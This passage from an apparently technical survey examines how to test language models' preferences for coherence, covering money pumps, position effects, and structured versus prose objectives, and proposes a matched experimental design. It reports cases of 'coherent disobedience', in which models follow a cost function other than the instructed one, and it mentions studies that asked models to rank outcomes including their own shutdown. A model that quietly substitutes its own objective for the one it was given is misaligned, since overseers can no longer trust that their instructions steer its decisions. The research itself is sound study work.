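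A model that switches between complete rankings can produce the same choice frequencies as one with a gap in its preferences. If it ranks the options $A^+$, A, B on half its runs and B, $A^+$, A on the other half, A beats B half the time, and so does $A^+$. The two explanations may be nearly equivalent, since incomplete preferences can be modeled as a set of complete rankings among which the agent is undecided. The multiple orderings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models could therefore reflect gaps.

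A gap is less clearly a defect than a cycle is. An agent with a gap between A and B might swap A for B, and then B for $A^-$, a slightly worse version of A. But it could just as reasonably have refused either swap. Gustafsson argues that the first swap is a mistake, and bases a longer argument against gaps on that claim. Rabinowicz has described a policy that avoids the loss, in which the agent makes a plan and follows it unless it prefers not to. An agent with gaps can avoid the loss this way without ever choosing against its preferences, but an agent with a cycle can't. Gustafsson objects that departing from the plan would not be irrational, but the agent is still free to follow it.

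### What a forced choice adds

A forced choice doesn't show whether an agent values two options equally or can't compare them, and it can create an ordering where the agent has none. If a model can't rank three outcomes and always picks the one whose description contains the largest number, its answers will be transitive, but they will reflect the order of the numbers rather than a preference among the outcomes.

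Language models fill gaps with rules like this when they reason about other people's preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked about bundles of those items. When the ranking didn't determine which of two bundles the person preferred, all four models almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They seldom said this was an assumption.

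Letting a model decline to choose helps only partly. When Hosseini and colleagues added the answer "there is not enough information to decide", Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at identifying undetermined questions about partial rankings, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose that answer when the ranking determined the answer. Separate "Equal" and "Depends" answers, as in *Mind the Gap*, are better than a single neutral answer, but they record how a model describes its position. The small-improvement test is a better check of what that position is.

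### Which differences make a different option

The money pump also requires that the contract at the end be the same option as the contract at the start. Schick pointed out that the academic might see "A less \$20, when I could have kept A" as a different and worse option than "A less \$20". If so, he can refuse to pay without contradicting any of his preferences.

Pushed far enough, this move excuses everything. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Write $A_B$ for "A when offered with B". The choices become

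$$A_B \succ B_A, \qquad B_C \succ C_B, \qquad C_A \succ A_C.$$

There are now six options, and each appears in only one choice. A utility of 1 for the three chosen options and 0 for the three rejected ones fits every choice, so there is no longer a cycle. If options are described this way, no set of choices between different pairs could fail a test.

Ignoring context entirely is no better, because it makes some sensible choices look inconsistent. Suppose a polite guest chooses a small apple over a big one, to leave the big one for someone else. She also chooses a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. These choices form a cycle, but they are sensible because taking the big apple is greedy only when the alternative is a smaller apple. If "the big apple, taken greedily" counts as a separate option, the cycle disappears, and her ranking from best to worst is big apple, orange,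 small apple, big apple taken greedily.

Gustafsson's rule treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. John Broome's rule treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The rules give different results for outcomes that no rational person could rank. Broome's rule would treat these as the same, which seems wrong if caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country are such a pair.

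Both rules handle a well-known puzzle about fairness. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. The coin favours Abigail, and now the mother strictly prefers that Abigail have it. Her preferences are consistent because she can reasonably care whether the treat was given fairly, so "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets it".

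An experimenter testing a language model needs a rule that is easier to apply than "what rationality requires". One workable rule is to treat two presentations as the same option unless the agent's objective gives it a reason to care about the difference. The experimenter lists the differences that count before seeing any answers. If the agent has no stated objective, the experimenter can ask whether a reasonable person could give such a reason. Under this rule, the academic's excuse fails if he cares only about rank and money.

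### A hard case: the pot and the currency trade

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, provides a difficult example. In its version of the *dictator game*, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, A keeps the rest, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. Most of the ten open-weight models in the study tended towards an even split in at least some wordings, but Gemma 3 offered nothing.

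They then described the same game as a currency trade. A trader offers to sell a \$100,000 position to an institutional buyer at a discount of $p$, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market price. In both versions, an accepted 30% offer transfers 30% from the chooser to the other side. Yet models offered less when the game was described as a trade, and the two Llama 4 models offered nothing.

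If a model's instructions had been to earn as much as possible, the rule would treat the two versions as the same option, since the payoffs are equal. Offering half in one and nothing in the other would then be inconsistent. If its instructions had been to be fair, the difference between the versions could matter, because two people with a pot to divide may have equal claims to it, while an institutional buyer has no claim to a trader's holdings.

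The prompts gave no such objective, so whether the inconsistency is real depends on why the models changed their offers. Cook and colleagues report that the disguise seemed to work partly by steering models away from the academic literature on these games. Phi 4, for instance, justified a 40% offer by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. Acceptance matters to Player A in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here Player A loses nothing if the offer is refused. At least in that response, the model was misapplying a result from the ultimatum game, and that mistake gives it no reason to treat the two versions differently.

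Several people would reject the rule. A decision theorist who puts no limits on what an agent may care about would excuse the shift whatever the agent's objective, though Broome replies that this makes the requirements of rationality ineffective. An economist who defines options by their payoffs would count the shift as inconsistent even for an agent told to be fair. Gustafsson would object to letting the objective decide, because he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. The rule allows an agent to care about this if its instructions are never to be exploited.

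The role in the prompt also mattered. The table shows the share of the pot that Cook and colleagues' regressions predict for four models when the prompt doesn't ask for reasons.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing, first-person wording | Playing, third-person wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
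| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |

An adviser has a duty to a client, so Scout's change from 1% to about 45% may be reasonable. The gap between the two ways of describing the same player is harder to defend. If the first-person wording makes the user the other player, as one could argue, it is odd that Maverick is more generous to the user while the Mistral models are more generous to a stranger.

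### How far the format moves the answers

Some format changes give an agent no reason to answer differently. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked five models 180 opinion-survey questions at temperature zero. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or had the model reply with a number instead of words. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

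Khan and colleagues also had models judge pairs of job application letters written in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did changing the model's role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach. They call the change of role trivial, which is debatable because an employer and an applicant can reasonably want different things from a letter.

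Gambee (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between 12 tasks, from writing a poem to designing a lethal virus. In one format the models answered freely, and in the other they had to name one of the options. Gambee fitted Bradley-Terry ratings with "do nothing" set at zero. Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats and both models, so the models preferred the same tasks to doing nothing in either format. But the sizes of the ratings differed, in some cases by more than sampling error could explain.

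Part of the reason is that both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely. The forced format made them pick one, so their answers produced a ranking of harmful tasks. The free format also gave the models room to reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of allowing refusals from the effect of allowing reasoning.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the effect of format. Hung put 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, to eight models in five formats. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the main results cover the other five. Of the variance that distinguished one model's ordering of the outcomes from another's, 87.6% depended on the format. The calculation leaves out whatever ordering all the models share, so the figure doesn't mean that 87.6% of a model's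 preferences are an artefact. The formats also posed different problems. In one, the model chose between two outcomes, and another measured how large a penalty the model would accept to collect points. Disagreement between formats is a reason not to rely on just one, but it doesn't show that the model's preferences are cyclic.

### The violations that remain

The clearest violations are reversals caused only by the order of the options. An agent with ordinary objectives has no reason to care about order, although in a forced choice, a habit of picking the first option may only mean that the agent ranks the options equally or hasn't ranked them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes a check with two identical portfolios, and some models still favoured one of them. This measures the habit but doesn't contradict any preference. The habit is a fault when it overrides a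 preference, for example when a model choosing between A and A plus £10 picks whichever comes first. It is also a fault when a model could have answered "equal" or "can't say" but instead changed its choice with the order.

Position effects are large enough that some of them are probably real violations. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts, shown in both orders. Order alone decided between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. When Trhlik and colleagues had models compare countries, the choice changed with the order in about 20% of trials, even though the models could reason before answering. These figures are upper limits on the real violations, because some of the pairs may have been ties. Some of the moral choices in which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed position may also have been ties.

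Trhlik and colleagues also found a violation that is harder to explain by indifference. They asked which country has the higher life expectancy within different writing tasks, and kept only the answers that stayed the same when the order of the countries was swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers still differed significantly in six of ten comparisons between settings. A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on the setting, though someone might praise its "vibes" differently on Reddit than in a school essay.

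Choices can also conflict with prices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports a reversal long known in people. Suppose a model picks a safe gamble over a risky one, but prices the safe one at \$4 and the risky one at \$5. The prices imply that it prefers the risky gamble, because it is indifferent between that gamble and \$5, prefers \$5 to \$4, and is indifferent between \$4 and the safe gamble. Its choice implies the opposite, so its preferences form a cycle, unless it gave its selling prices as a bargaining position.

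GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 showed the same cycle in their moral choices, and it remains after most of the corrections because it did not depend on presentation order. But the models had to pick one offence from each pair, so they may have been unable to rank the offences. Making one offence slightly worse and checking whether the choices changed would help determine whether they could.

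## How to compare an explicit objective with a prose persona

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to choose its suppliers and to care about safety, cost and speed of delivery. The manager can put this motive in the prompt as a table of weights or as a description of a careful buyer. A natural hypothesis is that, with the same underlying motive, an agent makes more coherent choices if it receives the motive in structured form than if it receives it in prose. In terms of cyclic triples, the hypothesis is

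$$c_{\text{structured}} < c_{\text{prose}},$$

where each $c$ is the share of triples that come out cyclic when the agent sees every pair in a fresh context. This is a claim about coherence only. An agent could bear it out while ignoring the weights completely.

### Reasons to expect a difference, and to doubt it

A prose persona leaves more room for different readings than an explicit objective does. "You care most about safety, then about cost, and then about speed" fits weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but it also fits 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Suppose a model uses the first reading in half of its contexts and the second in the other half, and the two readings rank three suppliers in opposite orders. The model is then equally likely to choose either supplier in each pair, so a quarter of the triples will be cyclic. Coin flips would produce the same rate, even though the model follows a consistent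 ranking each time it reads the prompt.

Weights also let an agent calculate a total for each option, and choices that follow the totals can't form a cycle. Getting numbers out of prose is less reliable. When Ford and colleagues had models give prices on behalf of briefly described users, the prices did not fit any single utility function. A table of weights in a prompt is still only text. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, go further and propose storing an agent's needs as numbers that developers can inspect, instead of leaving them implicit in a prompt. They have not tested the proposal.

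An explicit objective may not make a model's choices more consistent than a prose persona does. The model may already have a stable preference ordering. The seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* passed the transitivity checks in an ordinary choice task, which leaves little for a better prompt to improve. A model may also ignore the objective's weights or get the sums wrong, and Yamin and colleagues found that models struggled to adopt a cost function from the prompt. A vague persona could even be easier to follow consistently. If a model takes "careful buyer" to mean "always pick the safest", it can rank the options by safety alone, without doing any arithmetic.

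Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that text can change an ideal agent's choices only by changing what it can do, what it stands to gain or what it believes. If two prompts give the same motive and the same suppliers, only a difference in the information they carry could lead an ideal agent to choose differently. If the information is also the same, any difference in a model's choices must come from its sensitivity to wording.

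### Coherent and disobedient

Take three suppliers with scores out of 10, where a higher score is better (so a high cost score means cheap).

| Supplier | Safety (weight 0.5) | Cost (weight 0.3) | Speed (weight 0.2) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6.4 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.2 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5.8 |

The weights rank A over B over C. An agent that always chooses C over B, B over A and C over A is coherent, but it contradicts the given weights in every choice. It behaves as if it had different weights, such as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which would give A, B and C totals of 5.0, 6.0 and 7.2.

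Another agent ignores the weights and picks whichever supplier wins on more criteria. A beats B on safety and speed, B beats C on safety and cost, and C beats A on cost and speed, so its choices form a cycle. But two of its three choices match the weights, so this incoherent agent follows them more often than the coherent one does. An agent that matches the weights on every choice can't produce a cycle, so every cycle contains at least one choice that goes against them. An agent can still go against the weights without producing a cycle.

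Coherent disobedience also occurs in real models. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gave models an exact record of which of two responses was better on each of five pass-or-fail criteria. The models could name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response had an advantage, they had to answer that the case was undetermined, and the prompt banned majority voting. Six models without reasoning still picked winners in 9% to 81% of these conflicts. When the two responses were swapped, the same response won in both positions in 577 cases across the models, and it always passed more criteria than the other. Majority voting on pass-or-fail criteria amounts to counting passes, which gives a ranking without cycles, so a transitivity test would not detect the disobedience.

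One way to measure adherence is to fit the agent's choices twice, once with the weights fixed at their instructed values and once with the weights free, and compare how well each fit predicts held-out choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* did this for 23 sets of numerical priorities that the researchers had put into words, and the fit with free weights predicted better. If the free weights predict well and the instructed ones badly, the agent is following some other objective. If neither predicts well, the agent may have no stable objective, or its objective may not be a weighted sum.

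Adherence to prose is harder to score. Pan and colleagues propose that instructions support a winner only if every weighting that fits them favours it. For "safety first, then cost, then speed", A's lead over B can range from about −1 to 3 depending on the weights, and the leads in the other two pairs can also be positive or negative. So the agent that chose C over B over A violated the explicit weights on every pair but did not violate the prose instructions. Pan and colleagues call it *silent value completion* when a model picks a winner in such a case without stating the extra assumption it needs. Adherence to the explicit objective and adherence to the prose are comparable only on pairs where the prose determines a winner, such as A against a supplier that is worse on everything.

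### Trivial rules and ceiling effects

In the example, an agent that picks suppliers in alphabetical order and one that considers only safety both get perfect scores for coherence and adherence. An experimenter can catch the alphabetical agent by randomly renaming the suppliers before each question, which makes its choices random, and can catch the safety-only agent by including pairs in which the safer supplier has the lower total.

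An agent that answers "equal" or "undetermined" to everything never produces a cycle either. When Pan and colleagues switched reasoning on in three models, the models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. An agent that always answered "undetermined" would have scored even better. But the test also included 3,402 comparisons in which one response was clearly better or the two were equal, and the models got all of them right, which an agent that always deferred could not have done. Researchers can easily run simulated agents with trivial rules through the same questions and publish their scores beside the models'. If a trivial agent scores as well as a model, the test has not shown that the model weighed anything.

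A different defect is the *ceiling effect*, where a test can't rank agents because nearly all of them pass. All six models without reasoning also got all the clear and equal cases right, so a test of only those cases would have given them identical scores, although their error rates on the conflicts ranged from 9% to 81%. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, all 28 fitted utility functions passed the researchers' threshold of 85% held-out accuracy, and each model's average was between 93.4% and 95.6%. This is good evidence that the models were coherent about those outcomes, but such a test would be poorly suited to measuring the effect of a prompt.

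Closer trade-offs can reveal more differences between agents. A and B are only 0.2 apart, and moving 0.03 of the weight from safety to cost would reverse their order. But if every pair were that close, any agent that judged by rough impression would produce cycles at close to the 25% rate of coin flips, and the test would again fail to distinguish agents. Researchers can use a pilot run to find pairs of intermediate difficulty.

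### What else differs between the two prompts

Explicit weights settle trade-offs that a typical prose persona leaves open, so the two differ in content as well as form. If an agent does better with the weights, that may only show that more information helps.

The prompts may also lead the model to assume different things about the situation, a problem political scientists know from surveys. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) points out that people who read that a country is "a democracy" also become more likely to think it is in Europe, so researchers can't attribute their answers to democracy alone. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found that raising a product's price in a prompt led GPT-4o mini to also assume a higher past price and more expensive competitors. Its simulated demand first rose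 with the price and then fell, while people who answered a similar survey question became less willing to buy as the price rose. In the clinic's case, the model might treat a table of weights as a textbook exercise and a persona as a story, and assume different stakes in each.

Adding the same background to both prompts helps, but Dafoe and colleagues found that it equalizes only the details it mentions and those closely tied to them. They recommend placebo tests. Here, that would mean asking the model under each prompt about matters the motive shouldn't affect, such as the size of the clinic, and checking that the answers agree. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experimental design, but that could distort a consistency test, because a model told what is being tested may calculate more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

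Other differences are easier to remove. A persona is usually longer than a table of weights, so the shorter prompt needs neutral padding. Personas also tend to contain instructions, such as "never buy from a supplier with a poor safety record", which give the model a decision rule that the weights lack. This could matter a good deal, because in *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a set of tests based on the board game Ludo, most personas had weak effects, and the strongest effects came from one that named a concrete goal.

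The model's default preference ordering can affect its choices under both prompts. If a model already prefers safe suppliers, its choices will look coherent and obedient under either prompt, even if neither had any effect.

Finally, scores such as 9, 3 and 5 favor the prompt with explicit weights, because the model only has to multiply and add. A fair test also describes the suppliers in ordinary words, so that the model has to judge how safe each one is under both prompts.

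### A matched design

The following design is based on the known weaknesses of the tests and is not an established protocol. It centers on four prompts that separate the form of the motive from the information in it.

| | Exact trade-offs | Ranking only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured | Safety 0.5, cost 0.3, speed 0.2 | 1. Safety; 2. Cost; 3. Speed |
| Prose | "Safety matters to you as much as cost and speed together, and cost matters one and a half times as much as speed." | "You care most about safety, then about cost, and then about speed." |

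The two prompts in each column carry the same information. The exact prose gives safety half the weight and splits the other half 3 to 2, which yields 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Differences within a column therefore come from form, and differences within a row come from information. If the weights beat the prose ranking but not the exact prose, the strict version of the hypothesis is wrong, and designers could get the same benefit by writing more precise sentences. Nobody writes personas like the exact prose, and a designer who only wants to know which of two ready-made prompts works better can compare them directly, but the result won't show why.

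Two controls go with the four prompts. The first replaces the motive with neutral text of similar length to show the model's default ordering and usual rate of cycles. At least some of the motives should conflict with that default ordering.

The second control scrambles the weights, for example to 0.2 for safety, 0.5 for cost and 0.3 for speed. The totals become 4.8 for A, 6.4 for B and 6.8 for C, so an agent that uses the weights should reverse all three of its choices. The alphabetical agent and the safety-only agent would not reverse any. If a model is just as coherent with scrambled weights but makes the same choices, it may be responding to the presence of a table of numbers rather than to the motive.

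The comparison needs several motives, because a result from only one could depend on which motive was chosen. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* offers a systematic way to choose them, with all the weight on one criterion, split equally between two, or spread over all three. Motives with all the weight on one criterion are probably too easy for a test of coherence, since the agent can rank the options by a single score.

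Each motive also needs several wordings. That study used one wording per persona, so it could not show how much the phrasing mattered. When *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared three versions of a persona, the main effects kept their direction but changed in size and statistical significance.

Sessions should also be spread over time. Fresh contexts on a single day capture sampling randomness but not changes to the model or the agent's memory. Su describes personal agents that keep an account, a mailbox and a long-term memory while working through an open-ended stream of tasks. The experimenter can ask such an agent the same questions at the start and again after weeks of work, to see whether one form of the motive loses its effect sooner. The temperature should stay at the setting the agent will use in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*,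 warns that lowering it to reduce noise changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

### How many triples

Suppose the true cycle rates are 3% with weights and 6% with prose. In the simple noise model, these correspond to slips on about 3% and 6.4% of choices. The sample-size calculator at Select Statistics uses the formula

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

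where $n$ is the number of independent triples for each prompt. For a 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Then

$$n = 2.8^2 \times \frac{0.0291 + 0.0564}{0.0009} \approx 745.$$

The formula also shows that a ceiling effect increases the required sample size. If the rates were 0.3% and 0.6%, one would still be double the other, but the experiment would need about 7,800 triples per prompt.

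In practice 745 is too few, because triples share choices. Seven options make 35 triples out of only 21 choices, so each choice belongs to five triples. A slip between options that are $k$ places apart in the agent's ranking creates $k-1$ cycles at once, up to five for the best and the worst. If slips are rare and equally likely on every pair, the variance of the cycle count is larger than it would be for independent triples by a factor of

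$$\frac{\sum_k (7-k)(k-1)^2}{\sum_k (7-k)(k-1)} = \frac{105}{35} = 3,$$

where $7-k$ is the number of pairs that are $k$ places apart. As *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* explains, the remedy is to multiply the sample size by this factor, known as the *design effect*. That gives about 2,235 triples, or 64 sets of seven options. Those sets take 1,344 choices per prompt, whereas 745 separate triples would take 2,235, so the larger sets are still the cheaper option.

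The real factor is probably higher, because some sets of options will be harder than others and cycles will cluster in them. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), where models repeated each programming task 13 times, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. A pilot can estimate the design effect for this test.

Using the same sets of options under every prompt makes the comparison less noisy. Miller recommends comparing scores question by question, since some questions are hard for every model, and doing so removes that shared difficulty from the noise.

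Four prompts and two controls allow 15 comparisons between pairs of conditions. Testing all of them at the 5% level would probably produce at least one significant difference by chance, and the simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 15, raises the basic requirement from 745 triples to about 1,350. Naming one main comparison in advance requires fewer triples, and for this hypothesis that comparison should be the weights against the exact prose.

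## Evidence on whether the form of the motivation changes consistency

No published study appears to have given an agent the same motive in a structured and a prose version and then checked its choices for consistency by counting cycles, fitting utilities or running a budget test. Researchers have tested agents with personas, cost functions and value rankings, but the nearest studies either vary only one of the two forms or measure something other than coherence.

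Two studies had nearly the right materials to test whether the form of the motivation changes consistency. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025), which studied whether models can simulate an economics experiment on 522 real people, gave models the same 65 survey answers about a person as a list of questions and answers and as a life story that GPT-4o had written from the list. But the answers described the person without giving the model an objective to pursue. The models also had to imitate that person, so imitating an inconsistent person well would mean making inconsistent choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* created its personas from numerical weights but never showed the models the numbers.

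### Personas and budget choices

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tests most directly whether a persona changes a coherence score. The researchers gave four models two versions of the 25-round budget task that Chen and colleagues had used on GPT-3.5, one with two risky accounts and one in which the model divided points between itself and another agent. The baseline condition had no persona, while in 14 others the system prompt assigned a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation, for example by telling the model to act as a mathematician. The researchers ran 100 simulations per model in each condition. The table gives the average CCEI without a persona.

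| Model | Two risky accounts | Self and another agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |

No persona changed any of these scores significantly. The 14 personas, four models and two kinds of choice gave 112 comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.1 after correcting for multiple testing. But in a second set of experiments, which included the dictator game and a game about risk, personas did significantly change what the models chose. The researchers conclude that personas affect preferences but not rationality.

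Scores this close to 1 can hardly rise. GPT-4o and DeepSeek already had the maximum score on the risky accounts, so no prompt could have improved it. The scores had plenty of room to fall but didn't. The result is therefore decent evidence that a persona does not harm coherence on this task, but poor evidence that a better prompt would not help.

The two smaller models had a little more room to improve, and other changes did move their scores. Both scored significantly lower when all 25 decisions came in a single prompt, and lower again than the baseline when they had to pick from 21 listed options. The test was also fairly precise. The researchers calculated that 24 simulations per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 on the risky accounts. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 simulations should detect about

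$$0.01 \times \sqrt{24/100} \approx 0.005,$$

or somewhat more after the correction for 112 comparisons. Llama was 0.047 below the maximum. The calculation borrows its estimate of the variation between simulations from the GPT-3.5 experiment, though, and a less consistent model such as Llama probably varies more.

Each baseline prompt also included the model's answers from previous rounds, so a model that had split its points evenly three times could repeat that split. This might hide an effect of the persona that would appear if each round started in a fresh context. The CCEI depends only on the worst cycle, so a persona could also double the number of small violations without changing the score.

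The biggest limitation here is that the experiment compares a persona with no persona, and neither condition contains a structured objective. "Act as a mathematician" is not a motive, because it doesn't tell the agent how much risk to accept or how much to give away. Adding a structured objective would not have helped much on this task. An agent told to maximize its expected payoff from two equally likely accounts would put everything into the one with the better exchange rate and score a perfect 1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored 1 without that instruction.

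### Diagnosis with explicit costs

Yamin and colleagues did test a structured objective, the medical cost function described at the start. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of illness and, in a separate query, whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The answers to the second query amount to one of three actions: diagnose illness, rule it out or defer.

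They needed the probability because a decision alone doesn't reveal a preference. Suppose a model that can't defer diagnoses a patient as ill. If it puts the probability of illness at 0.6, it may regard false alarms and missed illnesses as equally bad. If it puts the probability at 0.2, it must regard a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm, since $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8 \times 1$.

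Write $p$ for the probability the model gave. The expected cost of each action is

$$L(\text{diagnose}) = c_{FP}(1-p), \quad L(\text{rule out}) = c_{FN}\,p, \quad L(\text{defer}) = c_D,$$

where the three constants are the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. Yamin and colleagues assumed that a model picks action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-L(b)}},$$

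and searched for the costs that made its actual decisions most likely. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to three options, with costs in place of utilities. With costs of 4, 20 and 2 and a probability of illness of 0.3, the expected costs are 2.8, 6 and 2. The model would then defer 68% of the time, diagnose illness 31% of the time and rule it out 1% of the time. Doubling all three costs would make the decisions less noisy without changing which action is best, so the researchers interpret only the ratios between the costs.

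They then scored consistency as the share of decisions that had the lowest expected cost, given the fitted costs and the model's own probabilities. They did this for the plain question and for three longer prompts. One stated a cost function, one repeated the probability the model had given earlier, and one supplied a reference probability the researchers had computed. They also asked the models to report their own costs, once for the task in general and once for particular patients, and scored the decisions against those.

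| Model | Plain question | Explicit costs | Own probability | Reference probability | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 82.2% | 77.4% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 74.6% | 77.3% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
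| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

An explicit cost function made a large difference only to Llama, whose score rose by 15 points. DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high thinking each gained less than 3 points, and GPT-5 with minimal thinking lost 5. The changes were larger within single tasks. Llama's score rose from 49.5% to 88.5% on heart disease, while DeepSeek's fell from 93.4% to 74.7% on diabetes. Across the 16 combinations of model and task, the score rose in 11 and fell in 5.

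The scores under the plain question may be too high. Yamin and colleagues report that the models almost always deferred in some of these settings. For a model that always defers, the fitted cost of deferral is close to zero, which makes deferral the lowest-cost action for every patient and gives the model a score of about 100%. An agent that answers "equal" to everything scores well for the same reason. GPT-5 with minimal thinking scored 98.6% on diabetes under the plain question, which may be such a case. If an explicit cost function leads a model to distinguish between patients, its score can fall even though its decisions are now better evidence of its preferences. Researchers could check for this by reporting how often each model took its most common action, since an agent that always took that action would match the model's decisions at that rate.

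Supplying a probability raised consistency far more than supplying an objective did. GPT-5 with high thinking rose from 74.6% to 100% consistency even when the supplied probability was its own earlier estimate. Part of the gain comes from how consistency is scored. Under the other prompts, the score uses a probability from a separate query, and repeated estimates for the same patient typically differed by about 0.1. A model that reported 0.45 may have acted on 0.55 when making its decision, and the score then counts a sensible decision as a mistake. When the probability is in the prompt, the model and the researcher use the same number. The 74–77% consistency under explicit costs may therefore understate how coherent those decisions were. A comparison of structured and prose objectives in this setting should put the same probability in both prompts.

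That comparison would be easy to add, because the method can fit costs to decisions under any prompt, including one that describes a careful doctor who hates to miss a sick patient. The study compares a structured objective with no stated objective, so even Llama's improvement might come from the extra information rather than its numerical form.

### Under, over and the wrong way

The same experiment provides much better evidence about adherence. Yamin and colleagues compared the cost ratios implied by a model's decisions before and after it received a cost function. They measured progress towards the target on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts equally:

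$$\text{progress} = \frac{\log_2(\text{new ratio}/\text{old ratio})}{\log_2(\text{target ratio}/\text{old ratio})}.$$

Suppose a model initially treats a missed illness as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt tells it to use a ratio of 8. A new ratio of 4 is halfway to the target, so progress is 0.5. A ratio of 16 overshoots, with progress of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 moves in the wrong direction, with progress of −0.5. Yamin and colleagues counted progress from 0.8 to 1.2 as on target.

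The ratios usually moved the right way. GPT-5 with high thinking hit the target more often than the other models and moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal thinking, GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and was the model most likely to undershoot. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move the wrong way. Moves the wrong way were more common for the cost of a missed illness than for the cost of deferral.

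The models' new decisions still largely followed some cost function. To show this, the researchers predicted how much each prompt would reduce the total cost of a model's decisions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions when they assumed the model would adopt the target exactly, and 0.91 when they used the cost function that fitted the model's new decisions. The second correlation is higher partly because that cost function was fitted to the same decisions whose cost it predicts. Still, it suggests that much of the shortfall came from models following the wrong cost function, and less of it from decisions that no cost function could explain. The previous section described the same coherent disobedience, which could harm patients in this setting.

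Stating explicit costs also shifted some models' probability estimates, although how bad it is to miss an illness has no bearing on whether a patient has it. When the prompt for the probability included a cost function, Llama's estimates typically differed by 0.22 from its estimates without one, compared with 0.10 between repeated estimates under the same prompt. For DeepSeek the figures were 0.16 and 0.09. The two versions of GPT-5 shifted only slightly more than they did on repetition. This is in effect one of the placebo tests that Dafoe and colleagues recommend, and two of the four models did poorly on it. Conversely, when the prompt supplied a probability but no costs, the models deferred less, as if deferral had a higher cost.

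When asked to state their own costs, the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. The costs they reported matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions. An agent that picked one of the three actions at random would match a third of the time.

### Personas that name actions

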